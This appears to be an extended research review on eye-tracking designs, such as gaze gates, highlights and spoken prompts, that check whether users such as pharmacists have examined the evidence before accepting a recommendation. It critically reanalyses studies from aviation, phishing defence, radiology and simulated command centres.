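Gaze carries some information about who will catch a mistake. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, put 19 airline first officers in a simulator with a captain who made errors on purpose. In one scenario, the captain asked for a flap setting at around 190 knots, above the 170-knot limit for that setting. The first officer could comply or wait, much like a user accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and the airspeed was on the display in front of them.

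In the four challenges the researchers analysed, successful pilots appeared to look more at the displays with the most relevant information and to shift their attention more as the challenge changed. This finding supports criteria that specify which data matter for each decision, but it is tentative because the researchers had set no hypotheses in advance about gaze during these challenges.

A harder test is whether gaze can predict the state or success of someone the system has never recorded. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to judge whether factual claims were true, with supporting evidence on the screen. Each person judged 12 claims, four without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. After each claim, they rated their mental effort and confidence in the decision.

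The researchers trained seven types of model on gaze and pupil size, each time leaving out one participant and testing the model on that person. They also tried models based on a questionnaire about demographics, experience with AI and trust in technology. The table gives the best result among the seven models, which slightly overstates their performance. Each figure is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

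| What the model predicted | Gaze and pupil size | Questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mental effort | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| High confidence | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Correct decision | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

For new users, gaze and pupil size predicted effort and confidence moderately well, but only weakly predicted whether the decision was right. A questionnaire that people filled in before seeing any claims predicted two of these three outcomes about as well.

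Sun and colleagues are more favourable, concluding that eye tracking predicted correct decisions relatively reliably. They base this on most of their models being right about 79% of the time. But participants decided correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the condition, so a model that ignored gaze and always predicted a correct decision would also have scored about 79%.

Some models did better when the researchers trained them separately for correct and incorrect advice. An interface could not use that approach, because it would have to determine whether the advice was correct before choosing a model. If it could do that, it could warn the user directly, without the eye tracker.

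The study also had few cases of people following wrong advice, the error that a verification interface is meant to prevent. People were right 82% of the time with incorrect advice and 78% without any advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They fixated on the evidence more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so many of them were probably checking the advice. Testing whether gaze can identify people who follow wrong advice would require a task in which more people do so. Predicting confidence would be a poor substitute, because AI advice raised people's confidence whether or not it was correct.

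### Why missing gaze is the stronger evidence

A missing fixation is better evidence that someone didn't check a value than a fixation is that they did, because there are many ways to look at a value without checking it but only a few ways to check it without looking. Mumaw and Billman similarly argue that pilots are unlikely to notice and understand information they haven't fixated on, although peripheral vision might help in some cases.

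Invented figures can illustrate the difference between looking at evidence and checking it. Suppose pharmacists verify 900 of 1,000 recommendations and skip 100. When they verify, they look at the kidney values 95% of the time and otherwise rely on memory or another source. When they skip verification, their eyes still land on the values 60% of the time.

| | Verified | Not verified | Share not verified |
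|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the values | 855 | 60 | 7% |
| Did not look | 45 | 40 | 47% |

Before the software has any gaze data, the chance that a user has not verified a recommendation is 10%. It rises to 47% if the user does not look at the evidence and falls only to 7% if they do. A prompt triggered by missing gaze would therefore be warranted nearly half the time, but it would catch only 40% of skipped checks.

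Even a missing look is weaker evidence of a skipped check when pharmacists often rely on memory or another source. If they did so in 20% of their proper checks instead of 5%, 180 verified recommendations would have no recorded look, and only 18% of missing looks would come from skipped checks. This could happen in a hospital where pharmacists routinely discuss kidney function before opening the record.

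A designer who needs evidence of more than looking must ask the user for a response. Mumaw and Billman suggest combining gaze with other measures, such as hiding the display for a moment and asking the pilot for a current reading. They consider the right control action perhaps the best evidence. A pharmacist who types in the filtration rate has at least noticed it, and one who enters a suitable dose before seeing the recommendation has also understood it. However, both steps are cognitive forcing functions, so they add time to every dose.

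## Delaying acceptance until the evidence has been looked at

A gaze gate delays only pharmacists who have not yet looked long enough at the kidney values, whereas a required typed entry delays everyone. Pharmacists who read the values first may never notice that the Accept button was locked.

The strictest version is a hard lock, which the user cannot override. If the tracker loses the pharmacist's eyes, or if the pharmacist read the values on an earlier screen, the dose has to wait. Adding an override button, marked something like "Already checked", lets people get past false triggers, but they may learn to press it every time. Danry and colleagues, who built the gaze-aware reading assistant, recommend treating gaze patterns as hypotheses about the user and making a wrong inference easy to reject. A hospital could also lock only high-stakes items. If 20 of a day's 400 doses involve drugs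 that are lethal at the wrong dose, the other 380 would go through without any lock.

The closest precedents are two research prototypes from web security, both of them hard locks.

### Gates on web forms and permission dialogs

*EyeBit* (Miyamoto, Iimura and colleagues, 2014) describes a browser extension meant to protect people from phishing pages. The researchers analysed the eye movements of 23 people and found that novices tended not to check the browser's address bar. Their extension disables every input form on a page, including password fields, until the user has looked at the bar. They hoped that checking the bar would become a habit, and that the habit would make training about web addresses more useful.

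Miyamoto and colleagues call their results preliminary. *Look Before You Authorize* (Javed and Shehab, 2017) reports that EyeBit was easy to learn and made people more accurate at detecting phishing sites, but gives no figures. Any such gain may be limited, since many students in Xiong and colleagues' phishing experiments looked at the address bar without knowing how to read it.

Javed and Shehab applied the same idea to the dialogs in which a Facebook application asks for access to personal data. Their extension disabled both the "allow" and "deny" buttons until there had been 30 consecutive gaze readings on the permission text, which took about three seconds at ten readings a second. (The paper calls each reading a fixation, although a typical fixation would last for about two readings.) They compared this gate with the ordinary dialog and with a timer control that enabled the buttons after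 three seconds, wherever the person looked.

In the first experiment, 60 people believed they were evaluating a browser controlled by eye movements. Each installed three small applications, such as a drawing program operated by gaze. All three requested the user's public profile, and the last one also requested a social security number, which no real Facebook application does. Afterward, the participants selected the requested permissions from a list.

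The second experiment tested whether the gate would still work once people were used to the dialogs. Another 45 people answered 30 dialogs in a row. The first 20 dialogs requested only the public profile, and the last 10 also requested the social security number.

| | Gaze gate | Three-second timer | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** (20 people per group) | | | |
| Share of permissions identified | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
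| Average gaze readings on the text | 38.2 | 33.3 | 14.2 |
| People who refused the social security request | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Experiment 2** (15 people per group) | | | |
| Share of permissions identified | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Average gaze readings, last ten dialogs | 40.3 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Share of social security requests refused | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

### Better awareness, much the same decisions

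The gate made people more aware of what they were approving, and the extra time alone does not explain this. In the first experiment, people with the gate identified significantly more permissions than the timer group or the group with no gate. In the second, they again identified significantly more than the timer group, but their advantage over the group with no gate was not significant. The gaze readings matter less because the gate required people to look at the text.

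In the first experiment, the timer group looked at the text almost as much as the gate group on average, but identified fewer than half as many permissions. The amount of looking varied much more in the timer group, with a standard deviation of 30.1 readings compared with 6.7 in the gate group, so some people with the timer probably studied the text while others barely looked at it. In the second experiment, after 20 repetitive dialogs, the timer group looked at the text hardly more than people with no delay. They seem to have spent much of the wait looking elsewhere, which the gate did not allow.

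However, Javed and Shehab also told the gate group to look at the permission text to activate the buttons, and they gave the timer group no such instruction. Telling people where to look can have a large effect without a gate, as it did in the laboratory phishing experiment. No group received the instruction without the gate, so the results cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the gate.

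The effect on decisions is much less clear. All three people who refused the social security request in the first experiment had used the gate. The researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.04, above the 0.016 threshold they used to correct for testing several outcomes. That test is also unreliable with so few refusals. If three refusals were spread at random among the 60 participants, all three would fall in the same group about one time in ten.

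The second experiment also found no significant difference in refusals, but it was far too small to rule out a real one. An experiment would need roughly 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 32%, and this one had 15. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.526 for the gate group's refusals, which is impossible for shares that average 0.32, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

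When the researchers explained the purpose of the first experiment, most participants said that they had noticed the request for a social security number and found it strange, but had approved it because they were in a laboratory and trusted the experimenter. Some had thought that the application would not work otherwise. People may overstate what they noticed once they know what a study was about, but the explanation is believable. The participants therefore had little reason to act on what they had read, which makes the experiments a poor test of whether awareness changes decisions.

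Pharmacists have a professional duty to reject a harmful dose, so awareness might lead them to act more often. However, anyone can see that a drawing program has no use for a social security number, while a kidney value needs interpreting, and a gate does not help with that.

### What the delay costs

Suppose a pharmacist handles 400 recommendations a day. A three-second timer that starts with each click on Accept would add 20 minutes to the day. Starting the timer when the recommendation appears would add less, because the pharmacist would be reading during the wait.

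A gate should take much less time, because it delays only the people who have not looked. In the earlier example with invented figures, pharmacists failed to look at the kidney values for 85 of 1,000 recommendations, which would mean 34 interruptions in a day of 400 recommendations. If each interruption lasted three seconds, the gate would take less than two minutes a day. Even if each lasted ten seconds, because the pharmacist had to work out why the button was grey, the total would be under six minutes.

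This saving depends on people meeting the criterion during ordinary reading. Javed and Shehab's criterion is probably too strict, judging by how quickly pharmacists compared pictures in the study by Tsai and colleagues. If a pharmacist can read the kidney values in one second, a three-second gate adds two seconds of staring. Over 400 doses, that comes to more than 13 minutes, which is most of the delay the timer would add.

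Requiring consecutive readings makes the problem worse, because a pharmacist who looks back and forth between the dose and the kidney value would presumably keep restarting the count. Adding up separate looks would solve this, and a shorter minimum would reduce the delay. But the gain in awareness came from requiring three unbroken seconds of looking, and it might be smaller with a looser requirement.

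### Making people handle the text

A designer can also force attention without an eye tracker. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of directing people to the one important field in a security dialog. In one design, a yellow highlight slid from the risky button to the field, and the button stayed inactive for five seconds. In another, people had to swipe the mouse across the field, and in a third they had to retype its contents. These obstacles appeared only when someone moved the mouse over the risky button, and users could cancel at any time.

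In the first two experiments, people recruited online thought they were reviewing games, but one game's website displayed a fake dialog that looked like it came from their own computer. In the first experiment, the dialog asked to install software from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, the game asked for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

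| | Suspicious request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Installing software** | | |
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% |
| Sliding highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |
| **Granting access** | | |
| Ordinary dialog | 51% | 57% |
| Sliding highlight and five-second delay | 27% | 36% |
| Sliding highlight and ten-second delay | 19% | 24% |

For software installation, the highlight with a delay halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected those from the real one. For access requests, however, the same design reduced agreement to harmless requests almost as much as to dangerous ones, and five more seconds of delay reduced both further. The longer wait seems to have discouraged people from agreeing without helping them tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Users could always cancel immediately, so the delay also made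 refusing quicker than accepting.

A gaze gate that locks only the Accept button would create the same incentive. If pharmacists started rejecting correct doses to avoid the wait, this would look like a success in a study that counted only wrong acceptances. Locking both buttons, as Javed and Shehab did, removes the incentive but also delays a pharmacist who has already seen that the dose is wrong.

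When people had to retype the publisher's name, 31 of 96 still installed software from the fake publisher. When asked afterward to identify the publisher, 23 of the 31 picked the misspelled name, so they had apparently noticed the spelling and gone ahead anyway. During pilot testing, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The other eight failed to pick the name they had just typed, so even typing, which takes far more effort than looking, did not guarantee that people took in the name.

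The third experiment tested whether people would notice a change in a dialog they had learned to dismiss. For two and a half minutes, participants clicked "Yes" as often as they could while the key field displayed only a running count. Then the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed it, compared with 59% with the sliding highlight and delay, 58% with the swipe and 73% with retyping. When the field was highlighted in yellow on black with no delay, 15% followed it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been looking for a way out of the more irritating designs, but the differences are large.

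In a follow-up a year later, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups that had seen the dialog only a few times. With the ordinary dialog, people were a third as likely to respond to the change after heavy repetition. Repetition also reduced the response with some of the attention-getting designs, but not with the two that made people interact with the text.

The plain timer may have done so badly in the permission study because it imposed a wait with nothing to do, whereas the delay tested by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues came with a moving highlight that pointed to the relevant field. Like the swipe, a gaze gate requires an action directed at the evidence. The swipe works with any mouse and needs no calibration, but it interrupts people who have already read the field. It took a median of 37 seconds the first time and still added three to four seconds after practice.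 Neither research group compared a gaze gate with a swipe, so there is no direct evidence that the eye tracker is worth its cost.

### Forcing people to think about AI advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions on decisions made with an AI system that, unlike those dialogs, offered advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but misidentified the ingredient to remove a quarter of the time.

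Three designs delayed the AI's suggestion. People had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image. The comparison group saw the suggestion immediately, with its explanation and sometimes the AI's stated confidence.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people in the comparison group followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people who saw no AI suggestion got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, reliance on wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

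The forcing designs did not improve accuracy overall. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. The designs helped when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this drop, and it may partly reflect chance. If it is real, the same designs would do more harm than good with a system that was right 98% of the time. An experiment on a gaze gate would therefore need to measure the effect on correct recommendations too.

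People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. The paper claims that people liked the most effective designs least, but it bases this on correlations between ratings and performance, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The forcing designs significantly improved the complete decision only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, although they helped these people and other participants about equally in identifying the ingredient.

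Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The paper reports that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging that risk is closer to the pharmacist's work than choosing ingredients is.

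The kind of thinking a design demands also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI system produced both a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, and another answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two offered no advantage and may have made things worse. People still found the what-if questions more helpful, so a hospital should not choose between a gate and its alternatives based on which one pharmacists say is useful.

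A gaze gate directs the pharmacist to look at the kidney values but doesn't guide how to interpret them. Looking is quicker than answering questions, but there is less reason to expect it to affect decisions.

### Gates for AI recommendations

No test of a gaze gate on AI recommendations appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, at least among recent preprints. One of the nearest projects is *GAZEAIDE* (2026), a tool for programmers who work with AI. The paper describes ways to use gaze during code review, such as fading code the programmer has already viewed, or turning viewed regions into a series of steps with explicit review marks. It presents these as possible applications and conditions for future studies, and does not claim that they improve review.

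In some tasks, a gate may be unnecessary because people will look at evidence that is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or call for more research. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same page. Participants overwhelmingly named this evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The results are not directly comparable because the first comes from self-reports and the second from clicks.

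The wording of the decision may also matter. In their first trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and added a five-minute limit. Only three people took part in those first sessions, but their behaviour suggests a simple alternative for the pharmacist's screen. It could display the question "What dose suits this patient?" beside the kidney values, instead of "Do you accept this dose?"

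## Highlighting evidence the user has not looked at

A highlight leaves the Accept button working, so it avoids most of the delay of a gate. But the pharmacist may not notice the highlight, or may notice it and click Accept anyway.

The software keeps a list of the items that matter for the decision and removes each one after the pharmacist has looked at it for long enough. For example, if the pharmacist moves the mouse towards Accept while the kidney values are still on the list, a bright border appears around them until the pharmacist looks at them. A designer can instead make unviewed items stand out by dimming each item after the pharmacist has viewed it.

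### Permanent highlights and explanations that follow the eyes

A permanent highlight needs no eye tracker, since the kidney panel could be yellow for everyone, but people get used to permanent highlights. In the dialog experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, a yellow highlight with no delay worked no better than an ordinary dialog on people who were in the habit of dismissing it. A border that appears only after a missed check would be rarer, and its sudden appearance might attract the eye.

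In radiology, a permanent highlight often marks a place where an AI system suspects disease. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lumps, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. They arranged the boxes to be right 80% of the time. When a lump was correctly boxed, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time may be because the radiologists were new to the task.

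All three radiologists were more accurate when the boxes were right, but one did much worse when they were wrong. This reader's correct answers fell from eight to two on 12 images where the boxes missed the lump, and from seven to two on 12 healthy images with a misplaced box. The other two readers' scores changed by no more than two images in either group. A border around unread kidney values gives no advice about the dose, so a pharmacist could not follow it blindly in the same way. But the pharmacist might take the absence of a border to mean that nothing on the screen needs attention.

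Gaze can also trigger information about something the user is already looking at. In *Your eyes explain everything*, Millecamp, Willemot and Verbert (2021) built a music recommender in which an explanation faded in at the side of the screen after the user had fixated on a song for 0.3 seconds. Forty-six people made a playlist with either this version, one that required hovering the mouse, or one that required clicking. Average usability was 77.5 out of 100 with gaze, 81.6 with hovering and 79.5 with clicking, but no rating, including usability, differed significantly between the versions. None of the 17 people in the gaze group found the explanations intrusive.

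No playlist is objectively wrong, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations improved users' judgement. The same design on the pharmacist's screen would show the kidney values beside the dose whenever the pharmacist looked at the dose. A designer could get the same result by always showing the values there, since nearly everyone who accepts a dose looks at it first.

### Cues in a simulated command centre

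Jei and colleagues tested cues, such as a warning message or a blinking red box, that appeared only when a critical change had gone unviewed for three seconds. Twenty-five military students each commanded two convoy missions, one with cues and one without, in an order that varied between students. They could hold or reroute the convoy and reassign three drones that searched for missile sites. The information was spread over three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display, and the eye tracker covered the main map. Twice in each mission, the experimenters gave the student a different task and then brought them back to a situation that required a decision.

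Each mission was scored out of 100, with 50% based on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on completion time and 15% on reporting air strikes that had come too late. Students scored significantly higher with the cues (F = 7.19, p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among those who began without cues (p < 0.001). Those who began with cues did about equally well in both missions (p = 0.770).

Practice could explain this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the cues add 5 points and the experience of a first mission adds 5 points to the second. Students who get the cues in their second mission would score 10 points higher with cues than without. Students who get the cues first would score the same in both missions, because they gain 5 points from the cues in the first and 5 from practice in the second. The average difference across the two orders is 5 points, which is the true effect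 of the cues, so an order effect of this kind would not change the overall result.

Other explanations also fit the data. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help only people who already know the task. Students who saw the cues first may also have learned what to watch for and kept watching for it after the cues were removed, which would hide some of the benefit. Jei and colleagues recommend an experiment in which each person sees only one version, which would prevent this carryover but require more than 25 people.

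The cues did not significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. The median time was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without for complex decisions, and 5 seconds with cues and 4 without for simple ones. The better scores must have come from something else, such as what the students decided or what they did during the rest of the mission.

The gaze data also do not show that the cues attracted attention. Students looked at the message area for a median of 4.7 seconds in the mission with cues and 6.1 seconds in the one without, but the difference was not significant. They spent significantly less time looking at the convoy's health bar in the mission with cues (13.2 seconds against 19.0). Jei and colleagues suggest that the convoy was in less trouble, so its health needed less watching. These times are totals for a whole mission. For a verification interface,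 it would be more useful to know how often a cue led someone to look at the change they had missed.

Of the 25 participants, 22 (88%) reported not noticing the cues, which is strange because the cues were blinking red boxes and warning messages. The interviewers asked whether anything had differed between the two missions, so some students may have seen the messages and assumed they were a normal part of the display. One student described seeing a message about a destroyed drone, checking the map to find out whether it had been in a critical area, and then deciding whether to replace it, which is the response a designer would want. Jei and colleagues also suggest that cues may influence decisions unconsciously, but say this needs more research. Unconscious influence would be of little use to a pharmacist, who has to read a number and work out what it implies.

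The study's control condition had no cues, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit came from using gaze to time the warnings or just from having warnings. A display that immediately announced every destroyed drone, wherever the commander was looking, might have raised scores just as much without an eye tracker. It might also have annoyed commanders by reporting losses they already knew about.

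### Reminding people which panels they have neglected

Jei and colleagues know of only one earlier system that guided attention this way in a military scenario. In 2014, Fortmann and Mengeringhausen published that system, which helped people supervise several drones. Jei and colleagues cite it as evidence that such cues can improve monitoring, but describe the task as relatively simple.

*EyeFrame* (2015) used a better control condition than the study from the year before. Participants played a game in which they guided firefighting robots to children and puppies in a burning building. Each robot had its own panel on the screen and wandered by itself, but it reached its targets faster if the player took over. The number of panels rose from four to ten during the game. The software drew a red frame around the panel the player had gone longest without viewing and a paler frame around the next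 most neglected one. Looking at a framed panel for about a third of a second cleared its frame.

The researchers divided 42 people into three groups: one with the gaze-based frames, one with frames that jumped between panels at random every second or two, and one with no frames. With seven or more panels, the group with gaze-based frames rescued more victims by about one standard deviation, so a typical player with these frames would have outscored roughly 84% of players without them. This group also spread its attention more evenly, whereas the other groups favoured the middle of the screen. People with random frames scored slightly lower than people with none.

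The random frames rule out the possibility that any flashing red border would have helped. They are a weak comparison, though, because the experimenters told that group that the frames were irrelevant. A frame that moved through the panels in a fixed order, or one based on where players had last clicked, would also have reminded them to keep moving, and neither needs an eye tracker. The developers criticise earlier general-purpose gaze aids, including one by Bosse and colleagues from 2007, for drawbacks such as permanently obscuring parts of the display or working only for search.

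The game also suited the method unusually well. New victims kept appearing, so the longer a player had ignored a panel, the more likely it was to need attention, and the software could give useful advice without any data on what the panels contained. On the pharmacist's screen, the most neglected panel may well be irrelevant, such as the patient's telephone number. A hospital would have to list the relevant data for each drug before this kind of highlighting made sense.

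### Circles on chest X-rays

Nobody can list in advance the places a reader should look on an X-ray, because a tumour can be anywhere in the lungs. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, follow earlier work in dividing missed targets into search errors, where the reader never looks at the target, and recognition or decision errors, where the reader looks at it but does not identify it. They cite a study in which readers had never fixated about a third of the lung nodules they missed. If radiologists miss 30 tumours in 100, highlighting unviewed areas could therefore help with about ten of those 30.

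The early success in this field came from marking places where readers *had* looked. In *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993) describe their 1990 study, which built on the finding that readers looked at missed tumours for an average of 2.44 seconds. This was nearly as long as they looked at tumours they reported (2.76 seconds) and much longer than they looked at healthy areas (0.51 seconds). A long look at a place where the reader reported nothing was therefore a sign that a tumour might be there.

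The software in the 1990 study circled every place the reader had looked at for more than a second, and the reader then looked at the image again. Detection improved by 16% on a measure that accounts for false alarms. Compared with a second look without circles, correct reports rose by 20% and false ones fell by 27%.

In a replication that did not use gaze, researchers circled places that were likely to contain tumours, and performance rose by 21%. This suggests that the circle itself caused much of the benefit, which casts doubt on the role of the eye tracker. Gaze could still be useful, because the replication needed another source of knowledge about which places were likely to contain tumours.

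Krupinski and colleagues then studied why by asking five trainee radiologists to rate how likely X-ray images were to contain a very faint simulated tumour. The score was the probability of rating a random image with a tumour above a random one without. When the trainees searched freely for 15 seconds, they scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing. They scored 0.61 when two lines on a blank screen showed them where to look before the X-ray appeared for a fifth of a second, and 0.77 when a circle on the X-ray also separated that spot from its surroundings.

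That separation has a drawback, because in a later experiment in the same series, the trainees were worse at detecting tumours outside the circle than inside it. Drew and Williams describe a similar problem with commercial detection software, whose marks on scans draw attention away from unmarked areas. A border around the kidney values might make a pharmacist less likely to notice an allergy in the next panel. An experiment that measured only kidney-related errors would not detect this.

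### Marking the areas that searchers had skipped

Drew and Williams expected people to find more targets if they could see which parts of an image they had not searched. They ran six experiments with 109 people, who looked for a faint coloured shape in outdoor photographs or, in one experiment, in textures that resembled mammograms. In the first three, people could hold down a key to tint the regions they had not fixated or, in other blocks, the regions they had. Neither tint reliably improved performance. In the fourth, a grey mask covered the whole image and cleared wherever a person looked, but people took longer and were no more accurate.

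The last two experiments came closest to highlighting evidence at the moment a user accepts a recommendation. After people answered, the screen showed only the 10 of 24 regions they had viewed least, and they could change their answer. In the fifth experiment, people found 80% of the targets with this reminder and 71% without it. But the reminder included the target's region in only about 8% of the images that had a target, and people found 46% of those targets. Even if they had missed all of those targets at first, the reminder would account for less than four points of the nine-point gain. Drew and Williams regard the gain as a false positive. It did not recur in the sixth experiment, which repeated the design with targets in half of the images instead of a quarter.

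Peltier and Becker (2017) reached a similar conclusion with 369 people in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Most of them searched crowded "Where's Waldo?" cartoons for one character, and the rest looked for a letter T among Ls. Only one image in ten contained the target, because targets are often rare in real searches. In the table, a hit means finding a target that was there, and a false alarm means reporting one that was not.

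| Task and display | Hits without feedback | Hits with feedback | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, grey cover clears where the person looks | 65% | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| Waldo, grey cover appears after the person looks | 66% | 53% | 9% | 10% |
| Waldo, grey cover clears by itself, region by region | 71% | 59% | 22% | 27% |
| Letters, grey cover clears where the person looks | 35% | 37% | 2% | 6% |
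| Letters, grey cover appears after the person looks | 35% | 32% | 2% | 3% |

The first result was encouraging but did not carry over to the letters. The second is more worrying for a verification interface, because dimming what people have viewed is one way to make the rest stand out. In the Waldo task, dimming made people give up sooner. They took an average of 19 seconds to decide correctly that Waldo was absent, compared with 30 seconds without feedback. They also returned to regions they had viewed much less often (13% against 30%). Peltier and Becker think people looked at one or two figures in a region, moved on, and felt no need to come back once the region had turned grey.

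Greying out the kidney values after the first glance would discourage the pharmacist from going back to compare them with the dose, and might suggest that the software had recorded the check as complete. It is safer to put a border around unviewed values and remove it once the pharmacist looks at them, because the values stay as easy to read as before.

Participants in these experiments searched for a target in an unknown place, so the failures do not carry over directly to checking a dose recommendation. An unviewed patch of a photograph is most likely empty, so the reminder sends people to many empty places, and they may struggle to recognise the target even when they reach it. Drew and Williams expect that feedback would work better if the software had the target's location. On the pharmacist's screen, the software has this information because the kidney values are in a fixed place, and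 a trained pharmacist can read them. Jei and colleagues had the same advantage because their software could identify which drone had just been destroyed.

This also helps to explain why the circles worked in the 1990 study. How long the radiologists looked at a place helped to indicate whether it contained a tumour, and they had enough training to benefit from a second look. But dwell time alone is not enough. Drew and Williams tinted regions more strongly the longer people had looked at them, and this did not help. Their graded tint covered broad areas of the image, including the target, whereas the circles marked a few places without obscuring them.

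### Adding an estimate of where the problem is

An AI system can supply the information that simple gaze feedback lacks. In *Did you miss it?*, Aresta, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) combined automatic detection of lung nodules on CT scans with radiologists' gaze, and report that this improved screening. They wanted the help of a second observer without the bias and the large amount of extra time that detection software can introduce. GazeX, the gaze-trained model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, marked an abnormal shadow behind the heart that only one of the radiologists had reported.

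*Beyond the First Read* (2025) presents RADAR, a system that does not use gaze. It compares a chest X-ray with the radiologist's finished annotations and suggests regions for a second look. On a set of simulated errors, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, and 44% of its suggestions were correct. More than half of the second looks would therefore have been unnecessary, and the share would probably be higher in a hospital, where misses are less common than in a set of simulated errors. Radiologists may still accept that for a disease as serious as lung cancer. RADAR suggests regions without naming a disease, which leaves the judgement to the radiologist.

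RADAR already identifies what the radiologist has not reported. Gaze data could distinguish regions the radiologist never viewed from those they studied and dismissed. It would be better to keep the AI's suggestion in both cases and change the wording, perhaps to "not yet viewed" or "viewed but not reported". Suppressing suggestions wherever the radiologist has looked would reduce interruptions, but Krupinski and colleagues estimated that readers had examined about 65% of missed tumours at length. The system would therefore withhold suggestions for most of the missed tumours it could have caught.

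The pharmacist's interface could make the same mistake if it removed the border at the first fixation and gave no further warning. For a drug that is lethal at the wrong dose, software that can compare the dose with the filtration rate should warn about a conflict even if the pharmacist has just looked at both numbers. A border for unread data is more useful where the software can identify the relevant evidence but cannot evaluate it, such as a doctor's handwritten note in a scanned record.

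## Spoken and written prompts after missed checks

A pharmacist may overlook a border around the kidney values, but a spoken sentence or a message over the Accept button is hard to miss. A prompt can also name the check, as in "Compare this dose with the filtration rate," which leaves the pharmacist less to work out than a yellow panel does. If the prompt is a question, the answer can show whether the pharmacist has taken in the number.

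These prompts interrupt the user. A pharmacist can finish a thought before attending to a border on the screen, but a spoken prompt breaks into that thought. The best evidence on whether the prompts are worth the interruption comes from flight simulators and office-like computer tasks, where people had no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Wording, channel and timing

The shortest prompt is a keyword, such as "KIDNEYS". It is quick to hear, but a pharmacist who has just read the kidney values on a paper chart may wonder what is wrong with them. A command such as "Check kidney function" is clearer. The software could also read out the value ("Filtration rate 25") so that the pharmacist doesn't have to look, but this works only for data the software can read.

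The software could demand more by asking for the patient's filtration rate, or for a dose that suits it, and waiting for an answer. If each answer took 15 seconds, asking about all of a day's 400 doses would add 100 minutes. Asking only after a missed look would add eight and a half minutes, using the earlier invented figure of 34 missed looks a day. But the software would then never question pharmacists who looked at the values without taking them in, and more than half of the wrong acceptances in the process-control experiments followed a full check. A hospital could reach some of these pharmacists by having the software also ask about a small random share of the doses where the pharmacist did look.

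*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of AI support for high-stakes decisions, offers some support for using questions. It reports that reflective questions led users to think more critically about the AI's suggestions and question its reasoning. The study compared reliance on the AI before and after adding each design, so practice may account for part of any change.

The wording of prompts should also allow for mistakes by the software. Danry and colleagues recommend light prompts with optional follow-up, and suggest that the assistant confirm its interpretation with the user. A pharmacist who has read the kidney values on a paper chart would be irritated by the false statement "You have not checked the kidney values." The prompt could instead read "Kidney values not opened on this screen. Seen elsewhere?", which would be accurate and which the pharmacist could answer with one click.

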